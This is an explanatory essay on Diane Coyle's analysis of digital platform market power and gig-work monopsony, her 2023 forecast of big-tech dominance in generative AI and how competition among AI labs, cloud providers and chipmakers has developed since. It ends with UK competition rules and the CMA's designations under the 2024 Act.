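# Diane Coyle on competition, market power and big tech in AI

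## How does Diane Coyle explain the market power of digital platforms?

Diane Coyle is an economist and the Bennett Professor of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge. She was a member of the Competition Commission, which then investigated mergers and markets in the United Kingdom, from 2001 to 2009, according to the profile *Diane Coyle* by ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics. She advises the Commission's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority. In September 2018 the Chancellor appointed her to the *Digital Competition Expert Panel*, a group of five led by the American economist Jason Furman. The panel's report, *Unlocking digital competition* (2019), recommended changes to the UK's competition rules.

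Market power is a firm's ability to set worse terms than effective competition would allow, such as higher prices, poorer quality, lower pay or higher fees. Coyle explains this power in digital markets mainly in two papers, *Making the most of platforms* (2016) and *Practical competition policy implications of digital platforms* (2018). She argues that the features that make a platform useful also tend to make it dominant, and that the tools competition authorities normally use to detect dominance are unreliable in these markets.

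### How dominance builds up

A multi-sided platform is a business that brings together two or more groups that benefit from each other's presence. Coyle gives the example of an online travel agency, where travellers want a wide choice of hotels and hotels want access to many travellers. Bazaars and stock exchanges are much older platforms. Smartphones, broadband and matching algorithms greatly expanded the use of platforms because buyers and sellers no longer had to meet in the same place or at the same time. Some firms combine a platform with an ordinary business. Amazon, for example, sells its own stock and hosts other merchants on Marketplace. Coyle concedes that economists have no agreed definition precise enough for regulators to apply.

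Part of the explanation is that information goods such as software are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, so the cost per user falls as the number of users grows. For example, a hypothetical service that costs 10 million a year to run costs 10 per user with a million users and 0.10 per user with a hundred million. A small rival with the same running costs cannot match the larger firm's terms. Railways and power grids also have lower costs per user as they gain users.

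Platforms also have network effects, meaning each user gains when more people join. Travellers go to Airbnb because it lists many properties, and owners list there because many travellers use it. Economists call this effect indirect, since each group benefits from the size of the other. Social networks also have direct network effects, which work within a single group, as when people join the network their friends are on.

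A new platform starts with neither consumers nor suppliers. To attract them, it usually subsidises the side that is more sensitive to price, often consumers, and recovers the money from the other. It loses money until it reaches critical mass, the size beyond which each new user on one side helps to draw in users on the other. If it charges consumers too much before then, some leave, suppliers lose interest, and the platform becomes less attractive to the consumers who remain. Coyle concludes that access to venture capital is a competitive advantage, because the firm that can bear the largest losses reaches critical mass soonest. She suggests this is one reason why the best-known platforms so often come from Silicon Valley and not from Europe.

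The two papers only touch on data. Coyle discussed it more fully in a November 2021 article, *Practical approaches to data in competition policy*, where she called the "data loop" a third barrier to entry, alongside network effects and economies of scale. An established firm uses its users' data to sell targeted advertising. It then uses the revenue and its insight into users to improve its service, which keeps those users and attracts others. Coyle accepts that each additional piece of data may be worth less than the last, but argues that a newcomer starts with none and may never be able to match what the established firm already has.

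An established platform can extend its position into neighbouring markets, which economists call envelopment. It adds a new group of customers and uses the revenue from them to cut the price it charges another group. Uber, for example, already had drivers and passengers when it moved into food delivery. Bundling can have a similar effect. A platform that would like to pay people to use a free service cannot easily set a negative price, but it can give them a second service with the first. A smaller firm that sells only one of the two has no other revenue to fund a matching offer. Coyle also noted that Google had bought nearly 200 companies by 2016 without intervention from regulators, which she attributed to their lack of tools for assessing this kind of market power.

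Coyle treats Google and Facebook as the hardest cases. Most people use one search engine, and advertisers choose the one with the most searches because they face a fixed cost in learning each platform's software and setting up a campaign. A rival would therefore need both better results and much cheaper terms for advertisers. Coyle thinks Google could make its results considerably worse, for instance by promoting its own products, before users left. Facebook users find it hard to leave because they cannot take years of photographs and contacts with them. In both cases, the platform has power over quality, which does not show up in prices.

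This theory explains why dominance is likely, but Coyle did not present it as a measurement. She wrote in 2018 that there was "scant empirical evidence" on how platforms affect markets and consumers. The theory also does not predict that every market will have a single winner. Fewer platforms can survive where users all want much the same thing, network effects are strong and fixed costs are high, and more can survive where tastes differ.

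### Why the usual signs mislead

Competition investigators can generally be reassured when consumers use several competing platforms at once, which economists call multihoming, because a platform with poor service will lose them. This is less reassuring if people use the platforms for different things, as they may with Facebook and Twitter. Among suppliers, the use of several platforms can instead be a warning sign. Coyle takes this argument from a 2017 model by the economists Heiko Karle, Martin Peitz and Markus Reisinger. Sellers who compete fiercely may prefer to be on different platforms, because buyers who do not check every site will then not compare them. Several platforms survive, and each can charge sellers high fees for keeping them apart. Sellers who compete less gather on one large platform, and platforms compete to be that one by charging low fees. The concentrated market may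 therefore be cheaper for sellers, and an authority that looked only at market shares would pursue the wrong case.

Profits are also an ambiguous sign of a platform's market power. In an ordinary industry, low profits suggest that competition is working. But a platform may lose money for years because it has yet to reach critical mass, and many fail without ever earning a profit. A platform may also be spending to secure a dominant position later, which is how the legal scholar Lina Khan interpreted Amazon's long run of low or negative profits. High profits are ambiguous too, since investors who backed a risky venture can reasonably expect a return.

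The most technical difficulty is defining the market. An authority cannot calculate a firm's market share until it has decided which products belong to the market. The usual method is the SSNIP test, short for "small but significant non-transitory increase in price". In the European Commission's version, set out in its 2024 notice on market definition, officials imagine that one firm controls a group of products and ask whether a lasting price rise, normally of 5 to 10%, would be profitable. If it would, that group is a market. If too many customers would switch, officials add the products they would switch to and repeat the test.

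An invented example shows what goes wrong. A news site has 1,000 readers, who pay nothing, and 10 advertisers, who each pay 0.30 per reader, so its revenue is 10 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 3,000. It then starts charging readers 1 each, and 400 of them leave.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0 | 600 | +600 |
| Advertisers | 3,000 | 1,800 | −1,200 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,400 | −600 |

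An investigator who counts only the reader side would find the charge profitable and conclude that the site is a market by itself, while one who counts both sides would find that it loses money and conclude that the market is wider. Each reader brings in 3 from advertisers, so the charge is profitable overall only if fewer than 250 readers leave. Without advertisers, it would be profitable even if 999 left. The investigator wants to know how readily readers switch, but the result also depends on the advertising rate. Nor can a five per cent price rise be tested on a free service, because five per cent of zero is zero and no percentage describes a rise from 0 to 1.

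Coyle called the traditional test "non-operational" for platforms. She was right about the arithmetic, but authorities have since found ways around the problem. The European Commission now treats the test mostly as a way of thinking about evidence, and for free products it may ask how users would respond to a small, lasting fall in quality. It used this approach in its case against Google over Android, and in 2022 the EU's General Court accepted the method without requiring a precise measure of the fall. The Commission can also define one market for a whole platform or a separate market for each side. Coyle had written in 2016 that officials could always look, case by case, at what users would accept as a substitute. However, the authorities have lost a standard procedure and some predictability.

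### What platforms are good for

Coyle gives the benefits of platforms as much attention as the dangers. She is openly enthusiastic in parts of the 2016 paper, writing that "Europe needs more of them."

The first benefit of platforms that Coyle describes is better matching. They make it easier to find someone to deal with, and some exchanges happen only because of that. eBay began with the sale of a broken laser pointer, which had very few potential buyers, none of whom the seller could have found in a local market. Platforms also offer variety, which matters most for things people cannot judge until they have tried them, such as books and music. A Spotify listener can discover tastes that a radio station's short playlist would never have revealed. Platforms bring idle assets into use too. Owners can earn money from a spare room or a parked car, and people who could not afford to buy the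 asset can rent it. Rivals may also improve. Coyle observes that some taxi firms responded to Uber with their own apps and cleaner cars.

Many of these gains grow with the platform, which complicates the case against dominance. Splitting a network in two would leave each traveller with fewer hotels to choose from, unless the two halves worked together. Users also receive benefits that the platform does not manage to charge for, so an inquiry that looked only at competition would miss some of what users could lose from an intervention. Coyle contrasts these benefits with slower losses, above all innovation that never happens because new firms cannot enter the market or suppliers have no money left to invest. Her example is journalism, whose advertising revenue has moved to Google and Facebook. She found no settled method for weighing the benefits against the losses, which is much of the reason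 she is cautious about drastic remedies.

### Power over workers and sellers

In 2016 Coyle was fairly relaxed about platform work. She argued that people had other options, so nobody would drive for Uber without benefiting from it. Her emphasis had changed by March 2025, when she told Project Syndicate in *Diane Coyle Says More…* that there was mounting evidence that the big platforms hold monopsony power (market power as buyers) and use it to keep "workers' wages or sellers' fees" below the competitive level. By sellers' fees she presumably means what sellers receive. The two positions are compatible, because a driver can be better off with Uber than without it and still earn less than several competing platforms would pay.

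She added that the evidence is very hard to assemble because the platforms control access to their data. She called only one piece of it unmistakable, the spread of non-compete clauses in American and British employment contracts, but it concerns employers in general and is weak evidence about platforms.

In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) combined randomised changes in Uber drivers' pay with a natural experiment in which some drivers could also work for a competitor. They estimated the elasticity of labour supply to Uber, the percentage by which drivers' hours on the app rise when pay rises by 1%. In the textbook model, an employer facing an elasticity *e* keeps a share 1/(1 + *e*) of what an extra hour of work brings in, so it keeps more when the elasticity is lower. Access to a single competing platform nearly doubled the elasticity and cut the implied share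 from 68% to about 50%. These estimates suggest that drivers' ability to work for more than one platform (multihoming) reduces Uber's market power but leaves much of it in place.

The 50 to 68% gap between pay and the value of extra work is implied by elasticities, and Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) warn in their survey, *Monopsony Makes it Big*, that such shares are difficult to infer this way because firms set pay in many different ways. The inference is especially difficult for a platform, which sets prices for passengers as well as drivers. Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, built a model that includes both sides and estimated it on public data about Uber. He found that the company's power over drivers lowers their earnings by 15%, and that passengers do not get lower prices in return. The 15% and the 50 to 68% do not contradict each other, because the first is a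 loss of earnings, but they give very different impressions of how large the problem is.

Other researchers have obtained data without going through the companies. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with 258 British Uber drivers who used their legal right to copies of their own records, covering 1.5 million trips. In 2023 Uber had introduced "dynamic" pricing, which separated the passenger's fare from the driver's pay, and had stopped showing drivers the fare. Uber maintained that its average cut was stable, and in these records the mean did stay at 25%, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. The amount Uber kept after paying drivers, per hour with a passenger, rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Binns and colleagues attribute this rise to the larger share Uber took of expensive trips. Drivers' hourly pay, counting waiting time and adjusting for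 inflation, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 in the year after the change. The drivers were volunteers, out of about 100,000 in the country, and the study could not separate the effect of the new pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

American data do not show platforms taking a steadily larger cut. *FairFare* (2025), a project that pools drivers' ride records for labour organisers to use, found that platforms' cut peaked at about 44% around 2021–22 and fell to about 24% in 2024 before rising again. Drivers guessed that the current figure was 55%, when it was 33%. Their error gives some support to Coyle's complaint about data, since the people with most at stake did not know the terms they were working on.

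Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, found that remote freelancers kept a substantial share of the gains because clients find searching burdensome and freelancers are not close substitutes for one another. This held even though the market had many more job seekers than jobs, which might be expected to push pay down to the minimum workers would accept. In 2016 Coyle made a similar distinction between professional platforms, where workers rely on their own reputations, and UberX, where passengers want a car quickly and do not mind who drives it. The evidence of monopsony so far comes mostly from work like UberX driving. The other half of Coyle's claim concerns sellers on marketplaces, but she gave no figures for them in the interview.

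## Why did Coyle conclude that AI would strengthen the largest technology firms, and has it?

In a February 2023 column, Coyle feared that a few firms would dominate generative AI but thought open-source models might prevent it. In a second column that August, she expected the largest technology firms to strengthen their position. So far her prediction has been more accurate for cloud computing than for AI models, where competition by late 2026 was much stronger than she had expected.

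### The two columns

Coyle wrote *Pre-empting a generative AI monopoly* (2023) just over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She called the cost of computing power "a substantial barrier to entry". Large language models (LLMs) needed enormous and fast-growing amounts of it, both for training and for everyday use. The models also ran on cloud services, a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated and that British and American regulators were already examining. She thought these firms might use generative AI to increase their power, much as platforms do when they enter neighbouring markets. If regulators did nothing, she thought, one or two firms might come to control generative AI, as she believed had happened in every earlier digital market.

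But she left the question open. Anyone can download and run an open-source model, so these models might keep the market competitive without intervention. Even if commercial models came to dominate, she wrote, open ones could take some of their customers, as Firefox had taken users from Google's Chrome and Android had from Apple's iOS.

Coyle's Firefox example reverses the order of events. Firefox, an open-source browser, came out in 2004 and took users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Google released Chrome in 2008 and could advertise it on its search page. Chrome overtook Firefox and went on to take most of the market. This history is less reassuring than Coyle's version, because Firefox weakened one large firm but another then became dominant. Android did win a large share of smartphones, but Google develops it, so that example shows one large firm using open software against another.

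In her August column, *Unlocking AI's Potential for Everyone*, Coyle was more definite. Big Tech's dominance, she wrote, "still looks secure". Her argument has four premises:

1. The best models were still improving as developers spent more on them, and might be close to acquiring unexpected new abilities. "Deep pockets matter."
2. The largest technology firms had the resources to develop and maintain the most powerful models.
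3. They were already bundling LLMs with their existing services.
4. Open-source models were too weak to stop them. A Google engineer had argued the opposite in an internal memo, but Coyle cited a comparison in which the large firms' services did much better on most criteria.

She allowed that the weakness of open models might not last. Her argument also assumed, without discussing it, that the firms with the most money would make the best models, or at least profit from them. The leading model at the time, GPT-4, came from OpenAI, a much younger company that relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. "Dominance" could also mean either control of the new market for models or continued control of the markets the largest firms already had, such as search, cloud services and office software.

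Coyle has held this view since. In *Sharing the technology wealth* (Social Europe, February 2024), she added that big tech firms had used "free" services to collect personal data and copyrighted material for training AI. In *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (Social Europe, May 2025), she wrote that American firms were so far ahead that any European challenger would need significant public support.

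### Which platform mechanisms carry over

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. LLMs are the best-known kind. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) compared the economics of these models with those of digital platforms.

Economies of scale clearly apply to AI too, since a developer pays for training a model only once. The same model can plan a holiday or check computer code, so the developer can spread that cost over many industries. AI only partly resembles a social network, though, because every answer uses computing power. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), which was reportedly close to the cost of producing them.

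Network effects are much weaker, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Developers can train on users' conversations, which resembles the "data loop" Coyle described for platforms, but Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. Stronger network effects could still develop. Within a year of OpenAI letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, customers had made more than 100,000, some linked to outside services. If outside firms build mainly for the chatbot with the most users, it will start to work like a platform.

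Korinek and Vipra add that a laboratory with a better model can extend its lead by using that model to write code and speed up research on the next one. Older platforms lacked this mechanism. It helps whichever laboratory leads, whether or not it belongs to a big technology firm.

The advantages of bundling and distribution carry over strongly to AI. Google and Microsoft have put generative AI into Gmail, Google Docs and Office, where people already work. At the end of 2023, Microsoft took 30% of spending on generative AI with products built on OpenAI's models, while OpenAI itself took 39%. Microsoft's share suggests how much an existing customer base helps a firm without a leading model of its own. Google had at least as large an audience and its own models, yet took only 7%, so distribution was evidently not enough by itself.

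### Who makes the leading models

Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, a month after Coyle's second column, when GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people choose the better of two models' answers. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points. The leaderboard converts a lead of Δ points into a probability of winning a comparison, 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), so OpenAI's model had a 55% chance of beating Google's. xAI was third, with a model released only 17 months after Elon Musk founded the company. Its rise shows that newcomers could join the leaders, at least if they had a great deal of money.

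The market has opened further since then. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the number of firms developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of firms offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight, and models typically held that position for only a few months. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Of the three firms, only Google was among the established giants Coyle had in mind in 2023. *Competition in GenAI*, from the think tank cep, also found foundation models "notably more competitive than we anticipated".

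Usage has been more concentrated than ability. SUERF's *Unpacking the AI supply chain* puts ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at 60% in 2024, despite a growing number of competitors. That figure is old, and the OECD warns that data on market shares are hard to obtain, so it is difficult to tell whether users have spread across more chatbots as the models have become more alike. Coyle's argument about search engines could apply here, since a firm whose users rarely switch can keep them after losing its lead in quality.

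### What computing costs protect

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023. Three more years at that rate would bring the cost to about $1.8 billion ($130 million × 2.4³), which few firms could afford.

Such extrapolations may be unreliable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. If Coyle's first premise means that whoever pays for the largest training run wins, this weakens it. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource"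 for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. If so, a newcomer would have to pay for a long research programme as well as a training run. It would also have less to copy, because the leading laboratories have published much less about their methods since ChatGPT appeared.

Matching an older model's performance has become very cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models in general fell more slowly, by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Both figures measure the cost of using models,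 not the investment a new developer would need, but they suggest that a lead loses much of its commercial value within a year or two unless the leader keeps improving. Customers' total bills may still rise, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

### How far open models limit prices

Coyle was right in August 2023 that open models were well behind. By November 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1, which almost anyone could download free, scored 81 points higher on the LMSYS leaderboard than the original GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. But it was still 73 points below the new leader, OpenAI's newest model, which would win about 60% of comparisons between the two.

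The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026) that open models limit what the leading laboratories can charge. The most widely used Chinese open model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A customer who thought Claude's better answers were worth an extra $5 per million tokens would switch to MiniMax if Claude cost more than $6.15. The larger the difference in quality, the more a laboratory can charge. Many customers paid $25, which suggests that they valued the difference highly.

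The gap may also be growing. In a comment on the essay, someone who co-wrote a proposal for a publicly funded European AI laboratory said that Chinese open models appeared to be falling further behind, and cited an American government evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If they are, the leading laboratories have more room to raise prices than Garicano and Saa-Requejo suppose.

The supply of open models also depends on what suits the firms that make them. Meta had little to lose by giving Llama away, because it was behind in AI and earned its money from advertising. Its licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, which kept the model from rival social networks. A firm in that position could stop releasing its models if it caught up.

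### Who funds and hosts the laboratories

Coyle's forecast looks more accurate further up the supply chain. In *The AI Value Chain* (2025), a background note for a joint workshop, the Bennett Institute for Public Policy and the OECD divided the industry into infrastructure, models and applications. They observed that few national strategies dealt with competition in cloud services, although these services were increasingly important. They also drew attention to the "complex relationships" between mostly American model developers, and to the risk that large technology firms would buy or hold back promising newcomers in applications.

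Those relationships give the large firms a stake in their competitors' success. By late 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had both invested in Anthropic, and Google was its preferred cloud provider. When one of these laboratories gains customers, its investors may profit from their shares and its cloud providers earn more from computing. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was developing its own models, could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. Yet OpenAI was strong enough in October 2024 to ask new investors not to back its rivals. Smaller laboratories had less choice. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence, and regulators took an interest in the deal as a possible takeover in disguise.

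Three firms held 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, according to figures the OECD cites, and Nvidia held 90% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI. The cep assessment found that Nvidia's dominance had increased since its previous review, despite competition from Google's own chips. Neither of Coyle's 2023 columns mentions Nvidia or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips. She was right that scarce computing power would give its owners market power, but much of the profit has gone to companies outside the group she worried about.

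The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. Few others could spend this much, which supports Coyle's premise about resources but does not show that the investment will be profitable. If models stay interchangeable and cheap, customers may receive most of the benefit.

### Will competition among models last?

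*Three theses on AI value capture* gives the more optimistic answer. A business that uses a model through a programming interface can change supplier by altering a setting. It also usually owns the data it uses to adapt the model. Laboratories must keep reinvesting what they earn, because competitors catch up if they stop. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the laboratories to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its revenue trying to stay ahead, and by 1980 needed rescuing.

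Korinek and Vipra also described fierce competition, with prices that barely covered running costs. But they noted that many platform markets had begun the same way, with firms losing money for years until the one or two survivors raised prices. A market can support more developers if it grows faster than the fixed cost of a leading model, and fewer if the cost grows faster. Korinek and Vipra did not know which would happen.

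Early figures from one leading company support the optimists. Anthropic told investors in May 2026 that it expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter, up from $4.8 billion in the first. Its revenue was therefore growing much faster than the estimated cost of training. But it expected an operating profit of only about $559 million, and reportedly expected to return to losses later in the year, so rapid growth may not be enough for the market to support all its present competitors.

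The claim about easy switching fits some customers better than others. A software company can compare models every month, but an office worker is more likely to use the assistant that comes with software their employer has already bought, which is the situation Coyle described in August 2023. The OECD expects switching to become harder as agents gain deeper access to companies' systems, because security concerns may push customers towards large suppliers that sell everything together. Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves accept that learning from use might give laboratories a lasting advantage in some fields, possibly including coding.

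They also expect chipmakers to keep their market power, and say the large cloud firms are among the companies with long-term supply contracts that newcomers cannot match. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* says that durable market power in AI remains "elusive". The evidence supports this for models, but much less for chips and cloud services.

### Inputs and relationships in her later work

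Coyle returned to the question of scarce inputs in October 2025, when she reviewed *The Means of Prediction* by the economist Maximilian Kasy on her blog. Kasy argues that a few companies control the data, computing infrastructure, technical skills and energy that AI requires, so they and their founders receive most of the value and decide what AI systems are designed to achieve. Coyle was broadly sympathetic and recommended the book to officials and politicians.

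There is good evidence for parts of this wider diagnosis. Korinek and Vipra report that 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 21% in 2004, and that researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power. Google and Meta can train models on material from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, while 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Synthetic data, which models generate, may reduce this advantage, though producing it takes computing power. The arrival of new competitors weakens Kasy's argument less than Coyle's 2023 forecast, because eight firms can compete hard on price and still leave everyone else with little say over what they build.

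Her newest work concerns the companies that use AI. *The business of business is relationships* (Coyle, 2026) divides firms' intangible assets into two kinds. Knowledge capital is knowledge that a firm can write down and sell. Organisational intangibles consist of relationships with employees, suppliers and customers, and depend on knowledge that is hard to record or copy. She argues that these relationships will remain firms' lasting source of advantage as they adopt AI. In slides from January 2026, *Is Generative AI coming for intangibles*, she traced the idea to a Dell executive's remark that the company's supply chain was its key intangible asset.

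This claim is about how firms that adopt AI will compete with one another, and it does not imply that AI suppliers will lack market power. Two bakeries that buy electricity from the same monopoly may compete on service and customer loyalty while both overpay for it. The slides in fact put data, algorithms and platform technology under knowledge capital, whose value they describe as "created or enhanced by market power".

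The argument suggests one limit on AI suppliers, although Coyle does not state it in the paper's abstract. An AI company that wanted to replace its business customers would need their relationships as well as its own model. That protection would weaken if AI could codify what employees know about suppliers and customers, and Coyle acknowledges in her slides that some assets could move from one category to the other.

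Coyle argued in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (December 2026) that a transformative technology becomes so cheap that its share of the economy shrinks. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%. If AI follows the same path, its price will keep falling, which fits strong competition better than the secure dominance she described in 2023. She did not discuss market power in the 2026 paper, and a small share of GDP does not rule it out. Local electricity networks, for example, are still monopolies, and regulators limit what they can charge.

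## What rules and public alternatives does she propose for AI?

Coyle wants regulators to make dominant firms open their services to competitors, and governments to fund an alternative to commercial AI. British law now gives regulators much of the power they would need to open up these services. But by late 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had designated firms under its new powers only in search and mobile phones, and was just beginning to consider AI assistants. Public AI projects have produced working models, but few people use them.

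### From the 2018 paper to the 2024 Act

In 2018 Coyle thought competition authorities could do a lot with their existing powers, by asking whether a platform was still innovating and by treating its acquisitions with suspicion. She doubted this would be enough, and named four areas for ex ante regulation (rules of conduct set in advance): interoperability, data portability, transparency for consumers and algorithmic pricing.

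Interoperability means that rival firms' products can work together through common technical standards. Coyle's model was Open Banking, under which the CMA made British banks share account data through common interfaces so new financial firms could build services on it. Data portability would let people take their personal data to a competitor. Its main weakness, she noted, is that a user who leaves a social network cannot take their friends along. Chatbots have much weaker network effects, so portability might work better for them. Someone who could transfer their past conversations and saved preferences would lose little by switching.

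Coyle proposed transparency about whatever firms compete on, which for a free service means its quality and its use of personal data. She wanted an investigation into algorithmic pricing but opposed making firms submit algorithms for approval, because she saw no good evidence of harm and thought regulators would always know less than the companies.

To put such ideas into practice, the expert panel chaired by Jason Furman, on which Coyle served, recommended a digital markets unit in its 2019 report. The unit would write a code of conduct for firms with "strategic market status" and could require data mobility and open standards. The panel also wanted merger authorities to consider the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood. Suppose a takeover has a 30% chance of removing a future competitor, which would cost consumers 1,000 million, and a 70% chance of saving them 100 million.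 An authority that asks only whether harm is more likely than not would allow the takeover. Under the panel's test, it would block the takeover because the expected loss of 300 million exceeds the expected gain of 70 million. The government did not adopt this test.

It did adopt most of the rest in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA can give a firm strategic market status in a particular digital activity if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. It can then impose conduct requirements on the firm or make a "pro-competition intervention" aimed at the source of the firm's power. Firms that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The first designations came in October 2025, more than six years after the panel reported.

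### AI and cloud services under the Act

The Act has no separate category for AI models, and covers AI only as part of an activity in which the CMA has designated a firm. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* lists the three designations of October 2025: Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covered the AI summaries above Google's results. The CMA left out Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but said it would keep that decision under review.

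Microsoft may be the next company the CMA designates. In May 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, which has more than 15 million commercial users and includes Windows, Word, Excel, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. It proposed designation in October. Consultation on the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed, and the CMA must reach a final decision by 13 February 2027.

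The CMA has been more lenient with cloud services. Its cloud inquiry provisionally found that Microsoft could use its software licences to weaken competing cloud providers, that it would gain by doing so, and that competition had suffered (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The inquiry proposed that the CMA's board should prioritise an investigation under the new Act. In March 2026 the board decided not to open one into either Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. The law firm Macfarlanes called this "a surprise move" in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), and asked whether the authority was making too little use of its powers.

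The CMA instead accepted steps that the two companies offered on interoperability and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, and promised to review progress after six months. By October they had cut their switching fees, but the CMA wanted more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*). In November it began asking developers about the software that controls who can log in to what, and about Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines (CMA, 2026, *Business software and cloud services*).

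The CMA is relying on voluntary action in cloud services, the market where Coyle's 2023 forecast has held up best and her case for rules is therefore strongest. Voluntary action brought lower fees within months, sooner than a designation could have. But the risk of an investigation gave the companies a reason to cooperate, and that reason weakens if they come to think the CMA will never open one.

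### Principles and interoperability for language models

In her August 2023 column, Coyle recommended general principles instead of detailed rules. She thought most decision-makers understood too little about AI to write good specific rules, and that companies would exploit this when lobbying. One principle was a duty of care, which would require technology firms to be cautious and reduce harm. British law already places comparable duties of accuracy and impartiality on news broadcasters.

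She accepted that principles can be hard to enforce. They also leave firms unsure what is lawful until a regulator or court applies them. The 2024 Act is a compromise in which Parliament set broad objectives, such as fair dealing and open choices, and the CMA writes specific requirements for each designated firm. The CMA, rather than Parliament, therefore has to know enough about the technology to write good rules.

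Coyle's principle for competition was interoperability. Telecoms companies follow common standards, so people can call customers of other networks. People can also withdraw money from another bank's cash machine, sometimes for a fee. She argued that digital platforms had closed themselves off deliberately, pointing out that they have little trouble connecting the services of companies they buy.

She would apply the principle to the connections between LLMs and other services, but probably not to the models themselves, because even their creators do not understand how they work inside. That reason is weak, since banks can share a cash machine network without understanding each other's computers. Her conclusion is still sensible, because many businesses can already switch models quite easily, but a competing assistant often lacks access to the user's email, files and calendar.

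Much of the technical obstacle to such access has since disappeared. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software and data. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it, but the standard does not oblige any firm to let competitors connect.

### The Microsoft 365 example

Coyle imagined a Microsoft 365 subscriber who wants to use Google's model, then called PaLM 2, without also having to take Microsoft's AI. Google's model would have to work with the subscriber's documents, and Microsoft would have to sell its software without its AI assistant.

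Microsoft now gives other AI companies a good deal of access to its software. In September 2025 it began offering Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot alongside OpenAI's. Anthropic also has a Claude add-in for Excel, and Google's Gemini Enterprise can search a company's Microsoft 365 files. But Microsoft chooses which models appear in Copilot, and a customer who picks Claude there is still buying Microsoft's assistant.

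Bundling remains contentious. In October 2025 the Australian competition authority sued Microsoft, which had added Copilot to its household subscriptions and raised the price. The authority alleged that Microsoft had not made clear to about 2.7 million customers that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot.

Technical access alone may not be enough. Suppose an office suite costs 40 a month, or 50 with the supplier's assistant, and a competing assistant costs 15. A customer who buys the suite alone and adds the competing assistant pays 55, which is 5 more than the supplier's package, so the competitor wins if its assistant is worth over 5 more to the customer than the supplier's. If the supplier sells only the package, the customer pays 65 to use the competing assistant, which then has to be worth over 15 more, even though the competitor has the same technical access.

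### What the earlier Microsoft cases decided

Coyle wrote that the 2001 decision on Internet Explorer and the 2007 decision on Windows Media Player had established her principle. This overstates the American decision. In June 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through the way it built Internet Explorer into Windows. But it set aside the separate finding that tying the browser to Windows was itself illegal. The lower court had treated such tying as automatically illegal, while the appeal judges thought software bundles might have real benefits and wanted the lower court to weigh these against the harm. The government then dropped the tying claim, so no court settled it.

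The European court upheld the finding on Media Player in 2007, but the remedy had little effect. Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without the player, and it could charge the same price for both versions. Computer makers saved nothing by choosing the one without the player, and very few copies of it were sold.

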